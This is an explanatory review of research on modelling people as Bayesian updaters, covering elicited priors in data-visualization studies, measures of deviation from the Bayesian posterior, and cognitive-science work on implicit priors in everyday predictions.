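# Treating human users as Bayesian reasoners: whether people hold priors, can state them, and should update by Bayes' rule

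## The three assumptions and how a Bayesian update works

In Bayesian inference, a reasoner holds beliefs as probabilities and uses Bayes' rule to revise them in light of data. Statisticians use it to estimate unknown quantities. Since the late 2010s, some researchers who study charts and interactive displays have also used it to model the people who view them. For example, a viewer might start with a belief about the share of voters who back a candidate, then revise it after seeing a poll. The researchers compare this revision with the one Bayes' rule would give. Psychologists, economists, and researchers who study how people come to rely on AI systems make similar comparisons.

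*Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data* (Kim, Kayongo and colleagues, 2020) sets out three assumptions that anyone who uses the model has to make. The paper's design idea, showing chart viewers what they ought to believe after seeing the data, rests on them. First, users have beliefs about a quantity before they see data on it. Second, they can state those beliefs when an interface guides them, and a probability distribution can represent what they state. Third, the more closely a user's change of belief matches a Bayesian's, the better.

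The first two assumptions, that people have prior beliefs and that they can express them, are descriptive claims about how people think, and an experiment could show either to be false. The third, that people should revise their beliefs as a Bayesian would, is a normative claim. It sets a standard for judging how people think, so no survey of what people do can settle it. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, explains why psychologists keep descriptive and normative claims separate. Anyone who assumed that people are rational and derived the standard from their behaviour would probably conclude that people are rational and need no help.

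Baron adds a further category, prescriptive models, by which he means designs for improving judgment, such as a sensible default in a pension plan. The category matters because Kim and colleagues word their normative assumption in two ways. Early in the paper, they say a user whose update comes closer to the Bayesian one has updated "more rationally"; near the end, they say closer alignment "is desirable". The second wording implies a reason to change how users update, but a reader can agree that the Bayesian update is more rational and still doubt that designers should intervene. Baron notes that a normative model can defeat its own purpose when ordinary people try to apply it, since the time spent calculating may outweigh the benefit of a better answer.

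### One update, step by step

Kim and colleagues use the example of dementia among residents of assisted-living centres in the United States. The true proportion of residents with dementia, θ, can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Before seeing any records, a user guesses that about 10% of residents have dementia, but with no more confidence than someone who had met ten residents and found one with the disease.

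The prior is the probability distribution that describes this belief. For a proportion, the convenient choice is a Beta distribution, a curve with two parameters, α and β, whose height at θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1). Kim and colleagues read α−1 as the number of imagined cases and β−1 as the number of imagined non-cases, so one case and nine non-cases give Beta(2,10). A user who knows nothing and finds every value equally likely has imagined no cases and no non-cases, which gives Beta(1,1), a flat line. The Beta(2,10) curve peaks at 10% but has a long tail to the right, so its mean is about 17%, and 95% of its probability lies between about 2% and 41%.

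Now the user sees a chart: of 1,000 residents in a chain of centres, 420 have dementia. The likelihood is how probable those data would be under each possible value of θ. If each resident independently has the disease with probability θ, the likelihood is proportional to θ⁴²⁰(1−θ)⁵⁸⁰, a narrow curve that peaks at 42%. Bayes' rule combines the two curves:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to"; after multiplying, we rescale the result so that its total probability is 1. The prior is proportional to θ¹(1−θ)⁹, and adding the exponents gives θ⁴²¹(1−θ)⁵⁸⁹. This is Beta(422,590), the posterior, or belief distribution after the data, with a mean of about 42%. In effect, the user has pooled ten imagined residents with a thousand real ones, and the ten barely change the result.

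Prior beliefs affect the result more when the chart covers fewer people and when the user is more confident in them. Suppose the chart reports 66 cases among 158 residents, which is again 42%. The user with the loose prior should then hold Beta(68,102), with a mean of 40%. Another user, whose prior is Beta(20,180), also thinks the rate is about 10% but is far more confident. After seeing the same chart, that user should hold Beta(86,272), with a mean of only 24%.

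| Prior | Data shown | Posterior | Posterior mean | Weight of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2,10) | 66 of 158 | Beta(68,102) | 40% | 7% |
| Beta(2,10) | 420 of 1,000 | Beta(422,590) | 42% | 1% |
| Beta(20,180) | 66 of 158 | Beta(86,272) | 24% | 56% |
| Beta(20,180) | 420 of 1,000 | Beta(440,760) | 37% | 17% |

The last column is easy to check by hand because, with a Beta prior, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed proportion. With n people in the data, the prior mean's weight is (α+β)/(α+β+n).

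Two people who look at the same chart should therefore end up with different beliefs. For each of them, researchers compute a normative posterior, the distribution that follows from applying Bayes' rule exactly to the person's stated prior and the data shown. This standard measures consistency more than accuracy. If the true rate is 42%, the confident user who follows the rule perfectly ends up eighteen points off. A viewer with the same prior who forgets it and repeats the figure on the chart is right but scores as a poor Bayesian. Baron distinguishes coherence, the agreement of a person's judgments with each other, from correspondence, their agreement with the world.

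The calculation also depends on a model of how the data arose. Kim and colleagues point out that, unless the researcher deliberately models bias, a Bayesian model gives the prior and the data equal credibility. A user might reasonably think that one chain's residents are a poor guide to residents elsewhere, and count the 1,000 as if they were 100. That user would reach Beta(44,68), with a mean of 39% and about three times the spread of the answer that takes the records at face value. A researcher who used the face-value answer as the standard would give the user a lower score.

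A Bayesian uses the posterior from one chart as the prior for the next, and the order of the charts doesn't matter. Someone who sees the 158 residents and then the 1,000 ends with the same beliefs as someone who sees them in reverse order. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, apply the same arithmetic to 240 people who watched an AI system get answers right or wrong. Here the unknown proportion is the system's accuracy, and the prior is a set of imagined past successes and failures. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of their data, describes each prior by a mean and an "effective prior sample size", like the ten residents above. A person who expects 70% accuracy, with a prior worth ten answers, and then sees four right answers and one wrong one should now expect 11 out of 15, or 73%.

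Some experiments ask about a claim that is either true or false. A single number, the likelihood ratio, then replaces the likelihood curve. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the rate can only be 40% or 10%, and the claim is that it is 40%. The likelihood ratio is 4 for a resident with dementia (40% / 10%) and ⅔ for a resident without it (60% / 90%). Under Bayes' rule, the user multiplies the odds of the claim by the ratio for each resident. A user who starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and then meets five residents, two of them with dementia, multiplies those odds by 4 × 4 × ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔, or about 4.7. The new odds are roughly 1.2 to 1, a probability of 54%.

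### Measuring how far a person is from the Bayesian answer

To score a person, researchers need a number for the gap between the posterior that the person states and the normative one. Kim and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = ∫ p(θ) log[p(θ)/q(θ)] dθ

If p is the normative posterior and q is the stated one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(p/q), with each value weighted by its probability under p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

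If the user who should hold Beta(68,102) instead states Beta(20,30), the mean is correct at 40% but the distribution is much too wide, and the divergence is about 0.26. If the user states Beta(63,107), the width is about right but the mean is three points too low, and the divergence is about 0.31. Quite different mistakes can produce similar scores, so Kim and colleagues also compare means and variances separately. The score also depends heavily on sample size. With a sample of 1,000 residents, the same three-point shortfall, with Beta(392,620) stated in place of Beta(422,590), gives a divergence of about 1.9, six times as large. Kim and colleagues caution that with large samples the measure can be high even when the two distributions are close together.

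Perceived sample size is a more intuitive measure. Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories of graphical inference*, describe it as the size of the random sample a Bayesian would have needed to see to reach the person's stated posterior. The user who went from Beta(2,10) to Beta(20,30) updated as though the chart had shown 38 residents instead of 158.

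### Where the model came from

Thomas Bayes's essay was published in 1763, and Pierre-Simon Laplace soon developed its idea into a general method. *Bayesianism* (Rescorla, 2024) credits the modern form to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who independently treated probability as a degree of belief, and stresses that the theory began as an account of how rational agents should reason. Psychologists took it up in the 1960s. *Bayesian statistical inference for psychological research* (Edwards, Lindman and Savage, 1963) defined probability as a measure of the opinions of "ideally consistent people", and Ward Edwards then tested real people against that ideal. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (1966), Phillips and Edwards varied the prior probabilities, the amount of data and the payoffs, and found that people usually revised their probability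 estimates too little. *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, online edition 2013) calls Bayes' theorem "the formally optimal rule", which is roughly the normative assumption that chart researchers later adopted.

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported so many violations of Bayes' rule that, as Rescorla recounts, many theorists kept it only as a standard for how people should reason and gave up on it as a description of how they do. It began to revive as a description in the late 1980s, when the psychologist Roger Shepard used it to explain how people extend what they know about one object to similar ones. John Anderson soon built Bayesian models of memory and causal learning, and in the 2000s cognitive scientists applied the approach much more widely, including to word learning and to how people infer each other's goals. Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019),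 in *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, extended it to charts. An earlier chart study had told participants which prior to adopt, but Kim and Walls's team asked each person for their own. They treated people's ability to give priors and update them as an open question, whereas the 2020 paper assumed it. Newer tools make the same assumption. *PriorWeaver* (2025), for instance, is an interface in which data analysts express what they expect by constructing a dataset, which the system turns into a prior for a statistical model.

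### Where the disagreements lie

Researchers who build such tools accept all three assumptions, at least as working ones. Kim and colleagues, who tested their approach on 4,800 people, concede that a stated prior captures someone's beliefs imperfectly but argue that it is still useful.

Many cognitive scientists think the mind does a good deal of Bayesian reasoning, and their view doesn't require anyone to state a prior. In the models of perception that Rescorla describes, the visual system makes the inference where introspection cannot reach it, and the perceiver may still reason badly about explicit probabilities. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP means "data-generating process"), people judged from images whether someone was over 21 and received an AI recommendation. According to the paper, a person's visual judgment may be roughly Bayesian while the person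 combines it with the AI's advice by some other rule. Tauber, Navarro and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian models of cognition revisited*, go further and propose using Bayesian models to describe how people think without assuming that their thinking is optimal.

Critics of the benchmark dispute the normative assumption. Some philosophers deny that people have precise degrees of belief, or that they must revise them by Bayes' rule, and some psychologists think a simple rule of thumb often serves people better than the calculation.

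Much of the disagreement is about two questions of fact: whether a belief exists as a distribution before anyone asks for it, and whether the interval a person sets on a slider reflects that belief or creates it. Some of it is about interpretation. When a stated posterior differs from the normative one, the person may have reasoned badly, or the researcher may have left out something the person had good reason to consider, such as doubts about the source. Even if the person made a mistake, people can disagree about whether a chart should try to correct it.

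## The case for treating users as Bayesian updaters

Researchers usually test a chart by asking people to read or compare values from it and counting the mistakes. In their 2019 paper, Kim and colleagues argue that this kind of test assumes an ideal reader would end up believing exactly what the chart shows. But people often already know something about the subject. Someone who has managed assisted-living centres for twenty years has good reason to shift their beliefs only part of the way towards the result of a survey of 158 residents, and an accuracy test doesn't measure whether they do. It also misses the reader who gets the percentage right and then trusts the survey as much as a census.

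The alternative is to ask people what they believe before and after they see the chart, and to score the change. In Northwestern University's *New Research Uses Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization* (2019), Jessica Hullman, who worked on both the 2019 and the 2020 studies, says that this approach can help researchers learn more about how people interpret charts and design better ones. Evaluators no longer have to think up questions that might expose a difference between two designs, because the same before-and-after questions work for any chart of the same quantity. The answers also show the direction of a mistake, such as holding too closely to an earlier belief or giving a small sample too much weight.

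Kim and colleagues argued in 2020 that badly stated priors matter less when an analyst looks at many charts in a row, because a researcher could check the whole series for odd patterns, such as beliefs that keep shifting without becoming more certain. They also count growing certainty without any shift as a sign of trouble. That can't be right as it stands, since a Bayesian whose new data kept matching the prior would also grow more certain without shifting.

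### From supplied priors to elicited ones

In 2017, Wu, Xu and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Towards a Bayesian Model of Data Visualization Cognition*. They expected it to be difficult to elicit priors accurately, so they supplied the priors themselves. Participants looked at sales charts and judged whether a fictitious tea company was "strong", with a 60% chance that sales would rise in any month, or "weak", with a 40% chance. The instructions gave the number of strong companies in every 100 as 10, 50 or 90.

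By Bayes' rule, each monthly rise multiplies the odds that the company is strong by 1.5 (60% / 40%), and each fall divides them by 1.5. A chart with nine rises and six falls therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4. The probability that the company is strong goes from 50% to 77% if 50 in every 100 companies are strong, from 10% to 27% if 10 are, and from 90% to 97% if 90 are.

Individual answers were off by about 20% on average, but errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, and the Bayesian model accounted for about 60% of the variation in people's answers. People who saw the same evidence gave different answers under different priors, and Wu and colleagues concluded that they must have used the prior. This evidence is weak because the difference was significant only at the p < 0.1 level and the answer slider started at the supplied prior, so participants who barely moved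 it would have produced the same pattern.

Newspaper readers aren't given a prior before they see a chart. Wu and colleagues noted that even in an experiment, a person given a prior of 50% might use 40% after reading gloomy news about the economy. For much the same reason, Kim and colleagues asked each person for a prior in 2019.

Their first study had 50 participants. Each guessed the proportion of women in the tech industry who feel that mental health often affects their work, then gave the probability that the true figure was within a quarter of that guess. Someone who guessed 20% gave the probability that the true figure was between 15% and 25%. The researchers fitted a Beta distribution to each participant's two answers. The participants then saw an icon chart of survey results and answered the same questions again.

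Only two of the 50 people (4%) came within one percentage point of the answer Bayes' rule gives. Another 22 (44%) ended up closer to the survey figure than they should have, 17 (34%) stayed too close to their own prior, and 9 (18%) moved away from the data. People also tended to be less certain afterwards than the rule prescribes.

The pooled answers were much closer to Bayes' rule than individual answers were. The researchers averaged everyone's α and β to get one group prior and one group posterior, then compared the group posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives for the group prior. The KL divergence was 0.11, against an average of 3.31 for individuals. One explanation from cognitive science is that each person reasons from a few samples of a belief instead of the whole distribution, so individual answers are erratic but their average is about right.

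A good average doesn't show that anyone reasoned in a Bayesian way, because errors that scatter around the right answer cancel out regardless of their cause. The result isn't trivial, though, because the crowd probably did better than it would have by copying the chart. The survey figure was about 17%, while in a later study the group prior for the same question had a mean of 36% and carried as much weight as a sample of about 30 people. If the first group's prior was similar, a crowd that ignored it and repeated the survey result, with exactly the uncertainty the sample size justified, would have had a divergence of about 0.4.

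### Four ways to ask, and a sample of 750,000

Perhaps the pattern came from the way the researchers asked. A question about the single most likely value might lead people to think of only one possibility. In a second study, Kim's team randomly assigned 800 people to one of four interfaces:

- the interval questions from the first study
- a text version of a "sample-based" interface, in which people typed five possible values one at a time and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100
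- a graphical version, in which they gave the five values by clicking on icons in a grid that looked like the chart
- "balls and bins", in which they placed 100 balls in bins that were each five percentage points wide

The interface made no consistent difference to how far people's answers were from the Bayesian one, although balls and bins did slightly worse. After seeing the data, 110 of the 200 people who used balls and bins built a roughly symmetrical pile across more than three bins. The researchers suspect that these people were following a rule of thumb about what a distribution should look like, in which case the tool was shaping their answers.

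The four groups strayed from Bayes' rule by similar amounts, which is only partly reassuring. Each person used a single interface, so the study can't show that one person would state the same prior in two different interfaces.

Sample size mattered far more. Half the participants saw the tech survey, which covered 158 people, and half saw data on dementia among 750,000 residents of assisted-living centres. The researchers worked out each person's perceived sample size. The mean was about 212 for the survey and about 360 for the dementia data, but a few very high values pulled up both. The medians were 41 and 52, so a typical participant treated the two charts as nearly equal evidence, although one covered almost 5,000 times as many people.

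The team then swapped the sample sizes, giving the tech survey 720,000 people and the dementia data 150, and got the same pattern, which rules out the topic as the cause. With the huge samples, even the pooled answers were no longer close to the Bayesian ones. Kim and colleagues concede that the chart may partly explain this. Each icon in the dementia chart stood for 600 residents, so the picture itself did not show how large the sample was.

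For their third study, they therefore tested a different chart, the hypothetical outcome plot. This is an animation that here showed a new possible result every 400 milliseconds. A computer draws each result at random from those that a sample of that size could produce. With 158 people the percentage jumps by several points, and with 750,000 it hardly moves. The team recruited 600 new people and compared them with 200 from the previous study. Half saw the animation and half saw a static chart.

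| Data | People in the sample | Median perceived sample, static chart | Median perceived sample, animated chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech survey | 158 | 97 | 166 |
| Dementia records | 750,000 | 216 | 734 |

With the small survey, the median person who saw the animation was almost exactly right. With the large one, the median more than tripled but was still about a thousandth of the true figure. The mean rose more, from about 810 to about 60,000, so the animation helped some people a lot and most people a little. Overall, the animation cut the divergence from the Bayesian answer by roughly 14%.

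This is probably the best argument for the approach. Both charts show the same percentage, so a test that asked people to read it off could easily have found no difference between them. The before-and-after method found a difference in how much weight people gave the percentage.

### Showing people the Bayesian answer

A computer that can work out what a reader should believe can also show the reader the result. In 2020, Kim and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with 4,800 people. Participants typed a best guess and dragged the ends of a slider to show how uncertain they were. They then saw the data, and some received help.

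One kind of help, the uncertainty analogy, was a sentence comparing the amount of information in the data with the amount in the person's prior. For example, someone with a Beta(2,10) prior, equivalent to a sample of about 12 people by the paper's measure, would learn that a sample of 158 contained about 13 times as much information as their prior. The other kind, the posterior visualization, showed the person their own normative posterior and briefly explained how the researchers had calculated it. The comparison groups saw the percentage with either the sample size in text or a shaded band for its uncertainty.

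The researchers also varied the topic and the sample size. To choose the topics, they first asked 200 people which dataset in each pair seemed more likely to have been manipulated. They used the dementia data, which got the fewest votes, and a poll on whether third-trimester abortion should be illegal in all circumstances, which got the most. Each appeared with a sample size of either 158 or 5,208.

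The table shows how often a randomly chosen person who received the help would be closer to the Bayesian answer than a randomly chosen person who saw only the shaded band. A figure of 50 in 100 would mean the help had no effect.

| Data | Sample | Uncertainty analogy | Posterior visualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 158 | 57 in 100 | 59 in 100 |
| Dementia | 5,208 | no reliable gain | 56 in 100 |
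| Abortion poll | 158 | 59 in 100 | 59 in 100 |
| Abortion poll | 5,208 | no reliable gain | no reliable gain |

Both kinds of help worked for small samples, though not dramatically. For large samples, only the posterior visualization worked, and only for the dementia data, where the authors warn that the gain may be too small to matter in practice. They suspect that people discounted the large abortion poll out of distrust, but their analysis only partly supports this.

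The success of the posterior visualization is less impressive than it looks, because the picture shows people the answer that the researchers then score them against. A participant could do well by copying it without understanding or believing it, so 59 in 100 is rather low. The analogy is a fairer test because it shows people only how heavily to weigh the data. It helped with both small samples, but the people who saw it were also the most likely to overshoot the figure in the chart. The researchers attribute this to rough mental arithmetic with the multiplier.

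Neither kind of help did much to correct people's certainty. People estimated the mean fairly well, and the most common result overall was to come within two percentage points of the Bayesian mean. But in every condition, most people remained less certain than Bayes' rule justified. The gap was largest for the large samples, where the average divergence was about 50, compared with 11 for the small ones.

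Asking for a prior may itself change how people update. To test this, both papers included people who saw the data and stated a posterior without stating a prior. Bayes' rule needs a prior, so the researchers used a group prior from other participants. In the 2019 paper, people who stated a prior ended up slightly closer to the Bayesian answer, but the difference was too small to be reliable. In the 2020 paper, they ended up closer in a pooled analysis for all four combinations of topic and sample size. Kim and colleagues suggest that stating a prior gets people thinking about uncertainty, and they recommend it to designers who want readers to think harder. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) similarly reports that people who first drew what they expected were less likely to see false patterns in noisy charts.

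Practice could also explain the 2020 result. People who had stated a prior had already used the slider once, and the score depends on how they used it the second time. Whatever the explanation, the result is a problem for the method. If being asked for a prior changes how people update, a study that asks for priors can't show exactly how people update when they come across a chart in a newspaper.

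### Correlations

Most of this evidence is about proportions. *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement* (Karduni, Markant and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to correlations, which range from −1 to +1. In its Line + Cone interface, users tilt a line to show the relationship they think is most likely between two variables, then widen or narrow a cone of grey lines around it to cover other relationships they find plausible.

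Karduni and colleagues also ran the check that was missing from the 2019 study by asking the same people for the same beliefs in two ways. For five pairs of variables, such as exercise and body weight, 92 people gave their beliefs with Line + Cone and with a much slower method, in which they chose between two candidate lines 100 times per pair. The two sets of best guesses had a correlation of between 0.26 and 0.45 for four of the five pairs. For income and height, the correlation was 0.12, which was not statistically significant. The researchers count these results as support for their interface.

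But these correlations are low for two measurements of the same thing in a session of about 25 minutes. Even a correlation of 0.45 means that one set of answers accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the other. Either the methods are very noisy, or many people had no settled belief to measure.

In the next study, 212 people stated their beliefs, looked at scatterplots of 100 points, and stated their beliefs again. The researchers compared the final beliefs with three predictions: no change in belief, the Bayesian posterior from the person's stated prior, and the Bayesian posterior from a flat prior, which ignores what the person said beforehand.

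The flat prior usually predicted people's final beliefs best, and its advantage was largest when the chart conflicted with what the person had said. When the chart roughly matched what they had said, "no change" was the closest match to the whole distribution. This suggests that people saw no reason to change an answer that the data had confirmed, whereas a Bayesian would have become more certain of it.

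These scatterplots mostly agreed with what people already thought, and 100 points would outweigh most priors. So the team ran another study with 267 people, using charts whose correlations were either 0.25 or 1.0 away from each person's stated belief. The charts had either 10 or 100 points. The flat prior again did better than the personal prior, except on contradictory charts with a cone of uncertainty around the trend line, where the two did about equally well. People who saw the cone also changed their minds less in response to contradictory data than people who saw only the trend line. The team thinks this could be a sign of good balance between prior and data, though a critic might see stubbornness.

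In *Trust Your Gut*, Koonchanok, Papka and Reda (2024) asked whether stated priors make people's conclusions more accurate. Their 222 participants answered 24 questions about relationships such as the one between education and income. For each question, they stated a prior, saw a sample of 7, 15 or 30 points, and then stated a posterior. The researchers compared these posteriors with those of two simulated Bayesians given the same sample, one with the participant's prior and one with a flat prior. Overall, the simulation with the flat prior came closest to the relationship that had generated the data, followed by the one with the participant's prior, and then the participants themselves.

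The order changed when chance produced a misleading sample. Participants then drew the wrong conclusion least often, and the simulation with the flat prior did so most often. The stated priors evidently contained useful information. But Koonchanok and colleagues had set the "true" relationships by averaging the opinions of 61 online workers, so anyone who discounted a strange sample and relied on common sense would end up close to the right answer. The result might not hold where common sense is wrong.

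All these studies ask for the posterior right after the chart, when people may just be repeating what they saw. In *Belief Decay or Persistence?*, Gupta, Karduni and Wall (2023) showed 101 people charts that contradicted their stated beliefs, asked for their posteriors, had them play Tetris for five minutes, and asked again. The researchers expected beliefs to drift back towards the prior. More than half of the participants gave a somewhat different answer the second time, but there was no overall drift towards the prior. This is weak evidence against mere repetition, since people could still remember after five minutes where they had put the line.

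The most favourable recent result comes from *Information sampling and Bayesian belief formation in statistical judgment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which does not rely on stated priors. The study tracked the eyes of 421 people as they judged correlations in scatterplots. A Bayesian model that received only the points each person had looked at predicted their judgments with high accuracy, including usual mistakes such as underestimating the strength of correlations. On this account, people learn well from what they look at, but go wrong because they look at an unrepresentative part of the chart. If so, a designer would help readers more by guiding where they look than by correcting their arithmetic.

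### Would an invented number do as well?

Kim and colleagues found evidence in 2019 that ordinary readers have meaningful priors about the kinds of topics that appear in the news. Over 85% of the people who used the study's sample-based interfaces gave valid probability distributions, and people's own priors helped to predict their posteriors. A Bayesian model with personal priors had a WAIC score of 2315.7, compared with 3159.8 for the same model with either the group's prior or a flat prior. WAIC estimates how well a model would predict new data, and lower scores are better.

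Participants who had never thought about mental health in the tech industry and made up numbers on the spot might also have passed both tests.

The validity test was easy to pass. An answer was invalid only if the person gave the same value five times or had zero confidence in every value, so anyone who typed a few different numbers and claimed some confidence in them gave a valid distribution.

Invented priors could also have passed the prediction test. Suppose one person invents 10% and another invents 60%. Both then see a chart showing 42% of 158 people, and each answers halfway between their invented number and the chart's, giving 26% and 51%. With a flat prior, the model predicts 42% for both. With their invented priors, each weighted as about ten people, it predicts 40% and 43%. These predictions are poor, but they are in the right order and slightly closer. The group prior and the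 flat prior scored identically, which suggests that the comparison rewards predicting differences between people. Both models predict the same posterior for everyone who saw a given chart, so neither can explain why people's answers differ. Personal priors can, if people's first answers are related to their second. They are related if people stay near a number they invented, or if they habitually set wide or narrow intervals.

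People sometimes update in a way that would produce this pattern. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), participants judged how likely a project was to succeed. A Bayesian's belief would move most when the prior was close to 50%, but the participants moved by about the same number of percentage points whatever the prior was. If someone always moves by a fixed amount, their first answer will predict their last one even though they haven't weighed the evidence against the prior.

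The 2019 evidence shows that people's first answers carry information about their later ones, but not that people held those first answers as beliefs before the study. In studies by Karduni and colleagues, predictions from a flat prior were closer to people's final answers than predictions from personal priors. This doesn't contradict the 2019 evidence, because a stated prior can help to tell people apart even when Bayes' rule gives it more weight than they do.

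Their result makes one version of the objection less likely, at least for correlations: that people make up a number and then stick to it. If they had done so, personal priors should have done better than the flat one, but people largely dropped their first answers when the chart contradicted them. The researchers suggest that people had real beliefs but were less sure of them than their cones implied, though the first answers could also have been guesses.

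A better test would compare stated priors with something measured separately. Markant, Rogha and colleagues (2023), in *When do data visualizations persuade?*, measured 331 people's attitudes to COVID-19 vaccination and labour unions before asking for their priors. People who favoured vaccination tended to expect fewer infections and deaths in places with more vaccination, and those who were surer of their attitudes generally drew narrower cones. Arbitrary numbers wouldn't match people's attitudes like this. The link was less consistent for unions. Supporters expected less income inequality and higher economic growth where more workers were union members, but attitudes had little to do with answers on several other outcomes.

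A sceptic could still say that people worked out their answers from their attitudes when asked, rather than reporting a distribution they already had in mind. Even then, the answers would be reasonable inferences from something they believed, not made-up numbers.

Markant and colleagues also suggest that priors had a weak influence in the 2020 correlation studies because those studies used made-up data from no stated source. Using real data from named sources, they found that people with strong attitudes changed their beliefs less when the data went against those attitudes. Their explanation is a little odd, since people who doubt a dataset should rely more on their priors, and the earlier participants relied on them less. Perhaps the earlier participants didn't care much about the questions.

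The clearest evidence that people bring beliefs to a chart comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on asking for them. In *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026) chose scatterplots that had split a pilot group evenly between seeing a trend and seeing clusters, then varied the labels. Some labels paired variables that most people think of as cause and effect, such as study time and grades, while others paired variables that few people would connect, such as grades and the time it takes to get to school. The researchers measured the strength of these beliefs using other people's ratings from an earlier study. Across 60 online participants and 10 who thought aloud in person, those who saw the strongly linked labels were more likely to report a trend. When a pattern clashed with their expectations, people often explained it away, for example by suggesting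 that another variable was responsible.

This supports the claim that people have priors but complicates the claim that they combine them with data by Bayes' rule. The likelihood is supposed to come from the chart alone. If a belief also affects which pattern a reader sees in the chart, it influences the posterior twice, and a researcher who compares the reader's answer with the Bayesian one will conclude that the reader gave the prior too much weight.

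## The case that minds approximate Bayesian inference without stating it

Unlike chart researchers, most cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian don't ask people for their priors, because in their models a prior is an expectation that shapes a person's guesses whether or not the person can describe it. Someone who hears that a film has made $40 million so far and guesses that it will make $60 million in total has assumed something about how much films usually make. A researcher can use many such guesses to infer the prior that would produce them.

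If these scientists are right, people could have good priors and update them sensibly but still be very bad at stating them, for example on a slider.

### Rational analysis

Much of this work relies on rational analysis, a method John Anderson set out in 1990. A researcher identifies a problem the mind has to solve, describes the conditions in which people usually face it, and derives the best possible solution. The researcher then checks whether people behave as that solution predicts. Critics complain that the method gives researchers too much freedom to choose the problem and the conditions.

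The method can explain why a behaviour makes sense, but it leaves open how the mind produces it. Tenenbaum (2006) presents such theories as accounts of what human inference can do, and sets aside the psychological processes that carry it out. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), who defend the approach, deny that a good fit is evidence that people compute the optimal solution. A shortcut that took less computation and gave nearly the same answers would fit nearly as well. In their view, a Bayesian model helps explain why natural selection might favour one mechanism over another, even if brains didn't evolve to do Bayesian calculations.

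### Lifespans, film takings and pharaohs

The best-known demonstration is *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006), which gave 350 undergraduates short questions with one number in each. For example, if a film has taken $10 million so far, how much will it take in total? If a friend reads you line 5 of a poem, how long is the poem? Each student saw one of five numbers for each topic, and the instructions discouraged complicated calculations.

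The researchers collected real figures for 5,302 films, 1,000 poems, 619 cake recipes and so on, and used the distribution of those figures as the prior instead of asking these students for one. For the likelihood, they assumed that we are equally likely to come across something at any point in its course. If a film will earn T dollars in total, every running total between 0 and T is equally likely, so the likelihood is 1/T. The best guess is the median of the posterior, because the true total is equally likely to be above or below it.

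The shape of the prior determines how this guess should change with the number in the question.

| Quantity | Shape of the prior | Best guess for the total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespans | A bell curve around 75 years | The average for young people, a little above the current age for old people | Age 18: about 75 |
| Film takings | A power law: most films make little and a few make a fortune | The current figure times a constant | $40 million: about $60 million |
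| Pharaohs' reigns | An Erlang distribution: an early peak with a long tail | The current figure plus a constant | 11 years: about 17 |

The rule for films follows from a power-law prior, in which the probability of a total T is proportional to T^(−γ) and a larger γ means fewer blockbusters. Multiplying by the likelihood gives a posterior proportional to T^(−γ−1) for every total above the current figure t. Under that posterior, the probability that the total exceeds T* is (t/T*)^γ. Setting this to one half gives the median, T* = 2^(1/γ) × t. For the real film data, the multiplier is about 1.5, so γ is about 1.7.

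No single rule works for every quantity. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that multiplying current age by 1.5 would predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather will live to 112. To do well on all the questions, people need to know roughly how each quantity is distributed.

The students' median answers suggested that they did. For lifespans, film lengths, film takings, poems and terms in the US House of Representatives, the medians were indistinguishable from the Bayesian predictions, even though the researchers had not adjusted the model to fit the answers. The medians for cakes were also close, although baking times have an irregular distribution.

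The answers about pharaohs had the right pattern but were too high. The researchers then asked another 35 students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, and the median answer was 30 years, far too long. With a prior based on that figure, the model added about 12 years to the current reign instead of about 6, and its predictions closely matched the first group's answers. One group's stated belief explained the other group's guesses, so stated and implicit priors can agree, at least when researchers average over many people.

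Nobody knew the true distribution of time spent on hold, so the researchers looked for the prior that best explained people's answers. The best fit was a power law under which people expect to wait about a third longer than they have already waited. This can't count as a test of the model, because the researchers chose the prior to fit the answers.

### Would two remembered cases be enough?

Each student gave only one answer per topic, and each median summarised roughly 25 to 40 people, so the match might hold for the group but not for individuals. In a reply also titled *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) showed that a group could produce such a match even if each person knew very little.

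Each simulated person remembers just two cases of each kind, drawn at random from the real distribution. When asked how long a 50-year-old man will live, the simulated person discards any case below 50 and reports the smallest one left. Someone who remembers relatives dying at 70 and 89 would answer 70. If no case is left, the simulated person adds 30% to the number in the question. On most topics, the medians of these crude answers were closer to the real students' medians than the Bayesian model's predictions were. The worst failure was for a 96-year-old man, who would live to about 125 under the 30% rule. Adding 3% instead fixed it.

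People who each know only two cases should disagree a lot, so Mozer and colleagues checked whether their model predicted more disagreement than real students showed. The students' answers varied at least as much as the model predicted. The researchers concluded that the accuracy could come from averaging many people's answers, as when visitors to a livestock show guessed an ox's weight and Francis Galton found that their average was almost exactly right.

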